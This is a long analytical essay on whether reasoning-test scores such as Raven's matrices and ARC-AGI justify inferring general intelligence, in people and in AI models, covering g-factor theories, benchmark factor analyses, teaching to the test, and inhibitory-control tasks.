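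Real tests are close to this example. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, report that g typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests, which corresponds to loadings of roughly 0.63 to 0.77. They add that g also predicts school results, job performance, income and health. Giving people ten different tests, each with a loading of 0.7, would reduce the spread around the estimate of g from 0.7 to about 0.3. But about half of the variance on an eleventh test would still be unrelated to g.

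The best-known fluid-reasoning test for people is Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each item is a grid of patterns with one missing, and the test-taker works out the rules along the rows and columns to pick the missing piece. Its reputation as an almost pure measure of g would make it a natural model for a single test of general intelligence, but the psychologist Gilles Gignac disputed that reputation in 2015. He estimated that Raven's shares about half of its variance with g (a loading of about 0.7), that about a tenth reflects fluid reasoning apart from g, and that about a quarter is specific to Raven's. Some people are consistently better at matrices than at most other things, so testing them again wouldn't remove this last portion.

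### Rival explanations of g

The model describes correlations but doesn't explain them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts a set of thermometers with an economic index. Thermometers in one room agree because the room's temperature causes all their readings. An economic index summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause any of them to do well. If g resembles temperature, a good test detects something real that drives performance across tasks. If g resembles the index, a test score is one entry in a summary, and its correlation with the other entries needs a separate explanation.

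In van der Maas's own explanation, mutualism, abilities start out independent and help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to follow an argument, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. The model borrows its equations from ecology, where they describe species that benefit each other. For two abilities, once growth has stopped, the equations reduce to:

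- vocabulary = its own limit + M × reasoning
- reasoning = its own limit + M × vocabulary

M is how strongly each ability helps the other. If M is 0.3 and both limits are 10, both abilities end up at 14.3. A second child who differs only in having a vocabulary limit of 12 ends up with a vocabulary of 16.5 and a reasoning score of 14.9. Across a large group of children whose two limits vary equally and are unrelated, final vocabulary and final reasoning would correlate at 0.55. A psychologist who tested these children would find a general factor, even though the model contains no general ability.

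Correlations alone can't settle the matter, because, as van der Maas and colleagues showed, a mutualism model in which every ability helps every other equally predicts exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Data on how abilities grow can help distinguish the two. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in matrix reasoning, and those who were better at matrices gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than either g theory or investment theory. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reports the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. Simulations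 in that paper showed that such data would almost certainly have favoured a rival model if the rival had been true. Neither study manipulated vocabulary, though, so something unmeasured, such as better schooling, might have contributed to both kinds of growth.

Conway, Kovacs and colleagues defend a different account, process overlap theory, in which every test item requires several mental processes and no single process is common to all items. Some processes are specific to words or to shapes. Others belong to executive attention, which keeps a goal in mind and filters out distractions. Many different tests require these executive processes, and that overlap produces the general factor.

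In this theory, a person must succeed at each kind of process separately, so strength at one can't compensate for weakness at another. For example, if a person had a 90% chance of handling the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of handling the attention part, they would have a 45% chance of solving it. The same would be true of a verbal problem with the same two probabilities. Raising the attention part to 80% would lift both to 72%, even though the person had become no better with shapes or words. Conway and colleagues admit that the theory hasn't yet specified what the attention processes are. One candidate is inhibiting habitual responses, which may be part of why test scores correlate.

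Both rivals to g theory have critics. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to explanations based on overlap because some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards sometimes correlate only modestly, even though the two tasks look nearly identical. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. Gignac objected to mutualism because the general factor is already stable at age three, before abilities have had much time to strengthen one another. Van der Maas and Kan have published a rebuttal. Van der Maas and colleagues think all the explanations may be partly right. They mainly object to g theory because a century of research has produced no agreement on what g is.

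A person with a high matrix score will probably do well on other tests, whether the cause is one general ability, abilities that help one another grow, or shared attention. The explanations have different implications when a score rises in an unusual way. If the cause is one general ability, the score can rise without any change in that ability. Under mutualism, better reasoning should improve other abilities, but only over time. Under process overlap theory, the effect on other abilities depends on which process improved.

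### When scores rise and other abilities don't keep up

The Flynn effect is a natural test of this kind. James Flynn documented that average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade over the twentieth century, or 15 points (one standard deviation) over 50 years. In *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024) note that past gains in fluid reasoning were about twice as large as gains in crystallized knowledge.

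If a rise in g explained the whole change, scores on each test should have risen in proportion to its loading, so a test with a loading of 0.8 should have gained twice as much as one with a loading of 0.4. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, checked this with 1,187 children who took one or more of three editions of a standard IQ test between 1957 and 1999. Eight of the 11 subtests did not fit the expected pattern. By the model's estimate, general ability rose by 3.1 IQ points per decade. Vocabulary gained 3.25 points per decade less than this rise predicted, and showed no significant increase in a separate analysis. Coding, a speed test in which children match symbols to numbers, gained 3.25 points per decade more than predicted.

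The result is less clear than these two subtests suggest. Most of the departures were small to moderate, and the single-factor model fitted the data poorly. When Giangrande and colleagues compared children by date of birth, verbal IQ rose slightly faster than performance IQ, their measure of fluid reasoning, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The battery also had no matrix test.

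Some researchers call these uneven gains "hollow" because they don't reflect g. Giangrande and colleagues disagree. They write that iodine deficiency and brain injury also affect some abilities more than others, yet nobody dismisses that damage as hollow. This is a good argument that the gains are real improvements, but it also means that a real improvement can raise a score a lot without all other abilities improving as much.

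Throughout these changes, tests have kept correlating with one another within each generation. Andrzejewski and colleagues compared samples of Austrians tested in 2005, 2011 and 2018. Scores rose on all six subtests, most in completing number series and least in verbal comprehension. The share of variance explained by a single factor went from 0.908 to 0.892, a change that was not statistically significant. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) reports much the same for 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers between 1992 and 2016. A reasoning test can therefore rank people within one generation well and still be misleading when used to compare them with their grandparents. Psychologists cannot correct for this by subtracting three points a decade, because scores have recently fallen in some places. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid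 Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) reports such a decline in figural reasoning.

Practice can raise a test score without a matching rise in general ability, and it can do so in weeks instead of decades. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025), people who retake an identical cognitive test gain about 0.4 standard deviations on average, or six IQ points. Those who take a different version gain a little over 0.2, or about three points. But when the new items differ only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as with identical items, which suggests that people learn the type of problem as well as the particular answers. Some of the gain lasts for years.

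A higher score on a retest can be valid. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three possible causes: the ability itself may have grown, something irrelevant to the ability may have stopped lowering the score, or the person may have learned tricks that work only on that test. If a nervous candidate does better once she understands the instructions, her new score is more accurate. Memorising the usual matrix rules makes a candidate's score less accurate, an effect Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness.

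Two applicants might both score 2 standard deviations above average on a matrix test with a g loading of 0.7. One has never seen a matrix problem before, and her expected g is 1.4 standard deviations above average. The other would have scored 1 before he spent the summer on practice books that taught him only matrix rules, so his expected g is still 0.7. This practice effect is far larger than the usual gain from retaking a test. An admissions officer would have to ask how the applicants prepared, because their scores are identical.

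### The conditions the inference needs

For people, then, inferring general ability from a reasoning score is sound within limits. The inference depends on correlations that psychologists found by giving many tests to many people, so the person taking the test must belong to a population in which those correlations hold. Psychologists rarely need to check this for an adult from the society where they developed the test. They already know that such a person learned to talk, recognise faces and find the way home, and roughly how those skills correlate with puzzle scores. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, complains that the media ignore the differences between people and machines when they use IQ tests to rate AI. To find out whether AI systems have a general factor of their own, researchers have to test many systems on many tasks.

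The person must also have reached the score in roughly the same way as the people who supplied the norms. A loading of 0.7 applies to a group whose scores reflect a certain mix of ability, familiarity and luck, and heavy practice changes that mix. Keeping the items secret prevents people from memorising answers, but not from learning the type of problem, as the retest results show. The norms must be recent too, or an average member of a later generation will look gifted.

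A matrix score can stand in for other measures only where there is evidence that they correlate. Psychologists have good evidence that matrix scores predict results on other mental tests, school results and job performance. A trait that correlates only weakly with those scores, or that nobody has compared with them, needs a separate test. Employers also can't tell from a matrix score whether a candidate will keep a confidence or admit a mistake, so those who use reasoning tests still ask for references.

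Finally, the conclusion is only probable, and it is least secure for the highest scores. In the worked example, nine out of ten people who scored 3 standard deviations above average had a lower g than their score suggested. The example also assumed that tests correlate equally strongly at every level of ability. Ability differentiation is the finding that these correlations are weaker among more able people, and Conway and colleagues list it among the facts a theory of intelligence must explain. Where it holds, an exceptional score on one test predicts less about scores on other tests than the same loading would suggest for a score in the middle of the range.

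## Whether the same inference holds for AI systems

### How scores correlate across models

Researchers have looked for a general factor in language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, including summarising news articles, solving school maths problems and predicting the next word of a tweet. Most tasks correlated positively, with an average of 0.56. The analysis found three factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning, and core language modelling, which is skill at predicting text. Together they explained 82% of the variance. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, but reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, and with so few models the true figure could be zero. Models trained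 to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. However, the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, and 17 of the 29 language models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

A much larger study, Ilić and Gignac's (2023) *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a single strong factor. It compared 591 models on 12 tests, after removing near-copies from an initial 3,862 in a public repository. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

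Some of that extra strength is technical. Models don't get tired or nervous, and half of the tests had 300 questions or more, so luck affected the scores less than it affects people's. The tests were also rather alike. Nine of the 12 drew on the same collection of exam questions, and none measured spatial ability, memory span or speed. Most importantly for ARC-AGI, none of the tests used matrix puzzles. Ilić and Gignac call their three stand-ins for fluid reasoning acceptable at best, and two were maths tests. They leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models had already learned in training.

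Models also improve every year, and this alone can create correlations between benchmark scores. In a school with pupils aged six to 18, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, checked for this using 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, called the first component, explained 90% of the variance. When he removed the part of each score that the model's release date predicted, the first component still explained 77%. Models that score well for their release date on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on the others.

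Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened since developers began training models to reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. He admits that four models are too few to establish this.

Another of his arguments for hidden specialisation is weaker than it looks. Once he removes the common component, the remaining correlations between benchmarks are mostly negative and average −0.24. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remainders must then add up to about zero, and correlations among five such remainders average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition maths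 and PhD-level science questions were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and coding (0.53).

### Epoch's index and "Claudiness"

The research organisation Epoch AI built its widely used Epoch Capabilities Index on the idea of a common factor. Epoch AI explains that the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Few models take all the same tests, so Epoch works out which of two tests is harder from the models that took both. A model earns a higher score by doing well on harder tests. In the same way, we could compare runners from two different races if some people had run in both.

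This method would produce a number from almost any set of results, so the index's existence isn't evidence that models have a general ability. The evidence is that one number per model predicts the separate benchmark scores well, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports. In the post's principal component analysis of benchmarks from 2023 onwards, which used models with at least eight scores, the first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks that mattered most, they ranged from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a maths benchmark. Where a model had no score on a benchmark, Epoch estimated one from the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look a little more orderly than they are.

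The second component barely stood out from what random data would produce. Its weights were positive for tasks such as operating a computer and doing office work, and negative for understanding video and the hardest maths. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on coding agents.

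The post offers two explanations for the first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Scores would rise together in both worlds. This is much like the choice between a room's temperature and an economic index as a model of *g* in people, except that here a company's budget, rather than the economy, can make separate measures rise together.

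If an AI system's abilities all depend on a shared underlying ability, a high puzzle score is good evidence about tasks nobody has tested. If each ability instead depends on how much the developer invested in it, a high score shows that the developer invested in puzzles, and it predicts other abilities only if developers who invest in puzzles usually invest in those too. The prediction would be least reliable for unusual tasks that no developer had thought of, and a general intelligence should be able to handle those tasks.

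Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although such training could still improve other abilities. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model was trained for and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

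ARC-AGI-3 came close to being such a benchmark when it launched in March 2026. The leading models then did well on most other tests but all scored below 1% on this one, so whatever ability they shared did not carry over to learning small games. But scores this close to zero vary too little to show much correlation with anything.

### Why a common factor may not mean what it means in people

Factor analysis describes how test-takers differ from one another, not how able they are. Scores from a class of five-year-olds also yield a general factor. Ilić and Gignac point out that psychologists find general intelligence at every level of ability, whereas most people use "AGI" to mean human-level intelligence. When Krakauer writes that AI models exhibit general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms", he means that their scores correlate, which could be true of a group of quite weak models.

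The models are also few and closely related. Most use the same basic design and are trained on overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers compete on the same published benchmarks. In the sample of 591, Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies partly by comparing names and sizes, so many of the remaining models may still descend from the same few originals. If so, the results are much less certain, as they would be in a study of 591 people from a dozen families. Shared training text can also produce correlations by itself. Scores on law and ethics questions in this sample correlated at 0.98 with scores on health questions. A model trained on more internet text will score higher on both, whether or not it reasons any better.

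Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, and it is nearly as high for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as for those of the same kind (0.79). But one of the benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Benchmarks that include only recent models correlate less strongly.

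Another requirement is measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same ability in the same way in two groups. A woman who multiplies two eight-digit numbers in her head shows an impressive memory and great concentration, but the same answer from a calculator is not evidence of either. Psychologists check for invariance even when they compare one generation of Germans with the next. None of the studies above included people, so none could check whether the tests work the same way in people and machines.

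There is some reason to think that ARC-AGI doesn't measure the same thing in AI models as it does in people. If it did, puzzles that are harder for people should also be harder for models. ARC Prize deliberately looks for tasks that are easy for people but hard for models. When a model learns to solve such a task, we can't assume that it uses the same abilities a person would, or that it has the other abilities such a person would have.

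The inference for people also relied on Raven's matrices having a loading of about 0.7 on *g*. None of these four analyses reports a loading for any ARC-AGI test on the factor that models share. Without one, nobody can calculate how much a score of 99.9% should raise our estimate of a model's general ability, even if that ability exists.

### What happens when developers train for the test

The factor model shows that a test's loading would hold only as long as developers didn't train for the test. Suppose two models start out average at everything, and each developer then releases an update that raises its model's score on a puzzle test by 1.4 standard deviations. The puzzle test and a second test, on planning a delivery route, both have loadings of 0.7.

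The first developer has found a better way to train models in general. Its model's *g* rises by 2, which adds 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 to both the puzzle score and the route-planning score. The second developer has generated a million practice puzzles. These raise its model's specific ability enough to add 1.4 to the puzzle score, but *g* and the route-planning score don't change.

An observer who sees only the puzzle scores would use the loading to estimate that *g* rose by 0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1 in both models, and would predict that each gained about 0.7 in route planning. The first model actually gained twice that, and the second gained nothing. The observer can tell them apart only by giving them the route-planning test. Even that test fails if the second developer has also trained its model on delivery routes, which is why the contingent world is so hard to tell from the deep one.

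Developers do train for ARC-AGI. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) reports that some entrants in the 2024 competition trained on large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles. Entrants could also run their systems on the hidden puzzles several hundred times and use the scores to adjust the systems. The competition limited computing power during the test but not the training beforehand.

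Pfister and Jud's main target is o3, an OpenAI model that scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. They argue that two features of the grid puzzles make them far easier than most real problems. First, every rule combines a few simple operations, such as recolouring, mirroring or moving a shape, so the solver never has to work out what sort of problem it faces. Second, the solver can check a rule against the worked examples before submitting an answer. If there were 50 operations, a computer could try all 125,000 sequences of three and keep any that reproduced the examples. Real problems seldom allow such checking. Someone who tries button combinations on an unfamiliar coffee machine, for example, will spoil several drinks.

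They conclude that o3 succeeded through stored knowledge and enormous computing power, not intelligence. Their evidence is largely the cost, which they put at about $346,000, or $3,460 a puzzle. They also quote Chollet's view that the model had to search a huge number of possible programs.

The cost figures are less damaging than Pfister and Jud suggest. A cheaper version of o3 scored 75.7% at about $20 a puzzle, so the expensive search added only the last 12 points, at more than 170 times the price. The high cost also shows only that the model did a great deal of work, not what kind. People also solve puzzles by thinking of a rule, checking it and trying another. Evidence that o3 tried rules more or less blindly would count against it, but the cost can't establish that it did.

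ARC-AGI-3 addresses part of Pfister and Jud's criticism, because the player has to discover the goal and blind trial and error uses up actions. But a model that has worked out the rules can still run its trials in its own copy of the game, as Astra more or less did. Building an accurate copy is an achievement, but it is possible because the games are small and have fixed rules. Pfister and Jud propose testing each system once in each of several very different simulated worlds. One suggested world is a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe, where the system must make a chemical element using an alien body. Human experience and most training data would be useless there. But people could hardly supply a baseline for such a test, so it wouldn't show whether a system had reached human level.

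A system can also get the right answer from the wrong rule, even if nobody trained it for the test. The tiny puzzle in the section on ARC-AGI scoring had the rule "keep only the largest shape". A solver that instead kept only the most common colour would get both worked examples and the test grid right. It would fail on a grid with one blue shape of three cells and four separate red dots, but the puzzle has no such grid, so the solver would receive full marks.

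To detect shortcuts like this, a researcher can ask the solver to state its rule or change the puzzle so that the two rules give different answers. The second approach resembles the counterfactual tasks that Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used in 2024 to test how far models' analogical reasoning generalises. These tasks change an assumption in a familiar problem, such as the order of the alphabet. Pfister and Jud cite this work and several other studies as evidence that language models can abstract and reason to some extent, but not reliably. All of those studies are from 2024 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about Astra, but they do show why accuracy isn't enough. ARC Prize gives credit for the correct grid or for finishing the level in few actions, but doesn't check which rule the system used.

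### When a model improves on one test and not another

The September 2026 launch offers something like the second test in the delivery-route example. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor. If a big rise in one general ability had produced the ARC-AGI-3 result, Astra's index score should have risen too.

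The harness explains some of this contrast. It carries forward only a model's notes, so some of the 55-point rise may come from Astra writing more useful notes. That skill is valuable, but it affects scores unusually strongly under this harness.

The design of the index could also explain some of the contrast. If an index is the average of ten tests, a 20-point gain on one adds only two points, and a five-point loss on each of four others cancels it out. Tests on which both models already score close to the maximum can show little improvement. A flat index score can therefore hide large gains and losses. But an overall score of 61 leaves room to rise, so the contrast is mild evidence that much of Astra's gain was specific to tasks like ARC-AGI-3.

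In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) looked for the same kind of mismatch across many models. They compared scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests with rankings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models that scored higher on ARC-AGI did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena. Dhar and colleagues conclude that intelligence benchmarks are poor predictors of general competence.

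That conclusion relies heavily on LMArena. Voters respond to tone and layout as well as accuracy, and many everyday questions need little abstract reasoning, so even a perfect test of reasoning might correlate only weakly with LMArena rankings. Correlations are also usually weaker when a comparison includes only a few similar models.

Dhar and colleagues would rather measure how widely and reliably a model performs than ask whether it is intelligent. They object to realism, their term for the assumption that success on tests comes from a single inner trait. In their thought experiment, an engineer tries to give a robot "athletic intelligence" and fails to make it good at handball, badminton and polo. The example proves little, because they stipulate that no such trait could serve all three sports. Their claim that an evaluator can measure breadth without believing in a general trait is more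 convincing. However, anyone who certifies a system from one test needs that belief, or at least a dependable correlation in its place.

### The case that human-level AI is already here

A stronger argument for general intelligence in machines doesn't depend on any single test. In a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer firmly that it does. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that the four, who between them work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, spent a year discussing the question.

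Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their argument that we judge whether other people understand things by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test settles the matter, but the evidence accumulates. They think fairness requires the same standard for machines. They argue that current models converse well enough to meet Turing's standard and perform at a level comparable to human experts, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

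Chen and colleagues also answer common objections to calling models generally intelligent. They argue that a system can be intelligent without setting its own goals, as the Oracle of Delphi would be if it gave accurate answers only when asked. They argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, because Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They acknowledge that models confidently state falsehoods, but point out that people have false memories and do the same.

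The appeal to accumulated evidence is a good one, because several weak signs can add up to a strong case. In the example near the start, passing one test raised the probability that a system was general from 10% to 26%. Passing five such tests would raise it to 97%, if a narrow system had a 30% chance of passing each test regardless of its results on the others.

But this works only if the signs are independent. If any system that passes one of the tests would pass all five, the other four passes add nothing and the probability stays at 26%. Correlations of about 0.7 between benchmarks suggest that the other passes add some evidence, but less than independent ones would. The source of the correlations also matters. In the contingent world, developers have prepared their models for all the obvious tests, so even a long list of successes doesn't show how a model would do on something they hadn't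 thought of.

In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging people and machines by the same evidence. He argues that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, could match any person's answers without being intelligent. In an ordinary grocery shop, he says, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it would not be enough if you knew that many people had worked hard to make convincing imitations. In Maudlin's view, we may infer intelligence from a person's behaviour because we know the person is built roughly as we are, and ignoring how machines differ from us in this respect would mean throwing away relevant evidence.

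The look-up table is a weak argument against existing models, since a table of that size would not fit in the visible universe. Maudlin accepts this but says he needs the table only to show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. But a certificate depends on how likely it is that something unintelligent produced the answers, and an impossible machine is little evidence about that. His fruit example is more persuasive. AI companies work hard to make models perform well on the kinds of tasks by which people judge intelligence, so good performance is weaker evidence from a model than it would be from a stranger on a train. However, Maudlin also told another commenter that no performance, however good, would be enough by itself, which makes it unclear what test results could add for someone who accepts his view.

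Other critics think that Chen and colleagues use the word "intelligence" inconsistently. Daniel Story, another commenter, notes that they define general intelligence by what people can do and then dismiss the demand for physical skills as a bias towards humans. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises them for moving from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as though the two were the same. The distinction matters for the factor analyses because models' scores can share a general factor even if none of the models is close to human level.

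The comment also conflicts with the benchmark that prompted the AGI headlines. Chen and colleagues address the objection that language models need vast amounts of text, while children learn concepts from a few examples. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays just as well as one who took a year. Chollet would consider the one who needed less experience more intelligent, other things being equal, which is why ARC-AGI-3 counts actions. Someone who accepts the chess argument can still believe that AGI has arrived, but Astra's efficiency in the games then gives them little reason to believe it.

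A commenter, nikolasdi, disputes the comparison between models' errors and human false memories. A philosophy professor who answers detailed questions can usually say roughly where her knowledge ends, and her mistakes probably cluster there. The commenter claims that a language model's mistakes are completely unpredictable. This assertion is probably too strong, but researchers can test it. A score that counts only correct answers would not show how predictable the mistakes are.

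## Inhibitory control in people, and what intelligence tests miss of it

Even in people, a high matrix score may be poor evidence of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response. Psychologists have designed tasks to measure this ability and compared the results with intelligence scores. *The Relationship between Executive Functions, Working Memory, and Intelligence in Kindergarten Children* opens with Jacob, an imaginary schoolboy who could read fluently before first grade and programs computers for fun, but often shouts in the classroom and clashes with his classmates.

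### Three tasks for measuring inhibition

In the Stroop task, a person sees the name of a colour printed in coloured ink and has to name the ink's colour. Reading is so automatic that it gets in the way. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the example of blue ink, which is harder to name when the word is "red" than when it is "blue". The usual score is the average time on mismatched words minus the average time on matching ones. Someone who averages 780 milliseconds (ms) on mismatched words and 700 ms on matching ones has a Stroop effect of 80 ms. The subtraction should remove whatever affects both kinds of word equally, such as how quickly the person recognises colours.

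The go/no-go task builds a habit of responding and then tests whether the person can withhold the response. Hedge, Powell and Sumner gave a version of it to British students in *The reliability paradox* (2017). Letters appeared one at a time, and the students pressed the space bar for three of the four letters in use but not for the fourth, so three quarters of the 600 trials called for a press. The main score is the percentage of no-go letters at which a student pressed anyway. Hedge and colleagues kept the rule on the screen so that forgetful students wouldn't look impulsive, and changed the letters in every block so that not pressing wouldn't become a habit too.

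The stop-signal task tests whether a person can cancel a response already under way, as a baseball batter does when he stops mid-swing at a bad pitch. A square or a circle appears, and the person presses the matching key as fast as possible. On a quarter of the trials, a tone shortly after the shape signals the person not to press. Stopping is easy when the tone comes early and almost impossible when it comes late.

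### Timing a response that never happens

A researcher can't time a successful stop directly, because the person makes no response. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) explains how to estimate the time with a race model. The shape starts a "go" process and the tone starts a "stop" process. The person presses the key only if the go process finishes first. The model assumes that the two processes run independently, so the tone doesn't change the speed of the go process.

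Suppose a woman's median response takes 480 ms, meaning that half her responses are faster and half are slower. When the tone sounds 250 ms after the shape, she manages to stop half the time. Her stop process must be finishing at about 480 ms, because a stop at that moment is too late for the faster half of her responses and early enough for the slower half. It began at 250 ms, so:

stopping time = 480 − 250 = 230 ms

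This result is fairly ordinary. Stopping typically takes a few hundred milliseconds, according to *Is there an inhibitory-response-control system in the rat?*, and considerably longer in people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The model also predicts that if the tone came at 150 ms, her stop process would finish at 380 ms, before most of her responses. If the tone came at 350 ms, it would finish at 580 ms, which is usually too late.

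The computer finds the delay at which a person stops half the time by playing the tone 50 ms later after each success and 50 ms earlier after each failure. If the person doesn't stop on exactly half the trials with a tone, researchers can adjust for it. In an example from Verbruggen and colleagues, a person completes 200 ordinary trials and fails to stop on 45% of the trials with a tone. The researcher uses the 90th fastest ordinary response (45% of 200) instead of the median. If that response took 470 ms and the average delay was 250 ms, the stopping time is 220 ms.

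People can make the task easier by waiting to see whether a tone will come. In theory, waiting doesn't change the estimated stopping time. If a woman slowed from 480 to 580 ms, the tones would soon come at 350 ms, and the estimate would still be 230 ms. But in practice waiting makes the estimates less reliable, so Verbruggen and colleagues recommend using the tone on only a quarter of trials and telling people not to wait. They also recommend checking the race model by comparing presses made despite the tone with ordinary presses. The presses made despite the tone should be faster, because only fast ones can finish before the stop process does. If they are slower for someone, researchers shouldn't estimate a stopping time for that person.

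A person can have a long estimated stopping time without being slow to stop. Some people occasionally press the key even when the tone sounds at the same moment as the shape, which gives them the most time to stop. They may never have begun to stop, perhaps because their minds had wandered, but the standard estimates treat these failures as slow stopping. This matters for any comparison with intelligence, because attention also affects scores on reasoning tests.

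Stopping an action on cue doesn't require much reasoning. Rats can learn to run between two levers and stop when they hear a tone, so researchers can estimate a rat's stopping time even though rats can't take a matrix test.

### Inhibition among the executive functions

Psychologists class inhibition as an executive function, one of the processes that direct thought and behaviour towards a goal. In Adele Diamond's 2013 model, the three core executive functions are inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility. *Assessment Tools for Executive Function and Adaptive Function Following Brain Pathology* explains that people combine these to plan, solve problems and reason. Diamond divides inhibitory control into interference control, which keeps distracting thoughts and sights from taking over, and response inhibition, which holds back actions. The Stroop task seems to need both, because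 a person has to ignore the word and avoid giving the answer it suggests.

If Diamond is right that reasoning draws on inhibition, a reasoning test should measure at least some inhibition. How much depends on how separate the functions are, which is hard to measure because no task involves inhibition alone. For example, a person may do badly on the Stroop task because she has trouble telling green from blue. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, call this the task impurity problem. They gave 137 college students several tasks for each function and used statistics to extract what the tasks for each function had in common. Poor colour vision affects a Stroop score but not a score on a task with tones and shapes, so this method should remove most of its influence.

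They studied inhibition, shifting (switching between tasks) and updating (replacing old information in working memory with new). According to *Binet's Error*, the correlations between these functions ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, so any two of them shared between 18% and 40% of their variance. A model with three separate functions fitted the data best. Among the more complex tests, inhibition was most closely related to the students' results on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves discs between pegs and sometimes has to move one away from where it must end up. Updating was most closely related to their results on a memory test.

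### Which functions go with intelligence

In 2006 Naomi Friedman, who had worked on Miyake's study, and her colleagues compared the same three functions with fluid intelligence, crystallized intelligence and scores on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. Only updating correlated highly with the IQ measures, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Studies of Executive Cognitive Functioning*. *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control* likewise reports that updating significantly predicted both fluid and crystallized intelligence, while inhibition and shifting did not.

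Inhibition may still correlate with intelligence, because it correlates with updating. Suppose, for illustration, that updating correlates at 0.7 with intelligence and at 0.6 with inhibition. Inhibition will then correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 with intelligence, even if it has no separate link to intelligence. An intelligence score would then account for only about 18% of the differences between people in inhibition.

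Updating has a fairly obvious role in a matrix problem, since the solver must remember one rule while looking for the next. Inhibition may matter less because the examiner supplies a quiet room, a clear goal and one item at a time, so little tempts the person to do anything else. This is only a possible explanation, but Miyake's result for the Tower of Hanoi fits it, because the tempting move in that puzzle is often wrong.

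Friedman's 2006 finding counts against theories that treat attentional control as the main source of differences in intelligence, including process overlap theory, one explanation of the general factor. But other evidence supports these theories. *Interference control in working memory* notes that researchers often use inhibition tasks to measure attentional control, and that most of their results link it to both working memory and fluid intelligence. Friedman's finding is therefore good evidence that updating matters more than inhibition, but weaker evidence that inhibition hardly matters.

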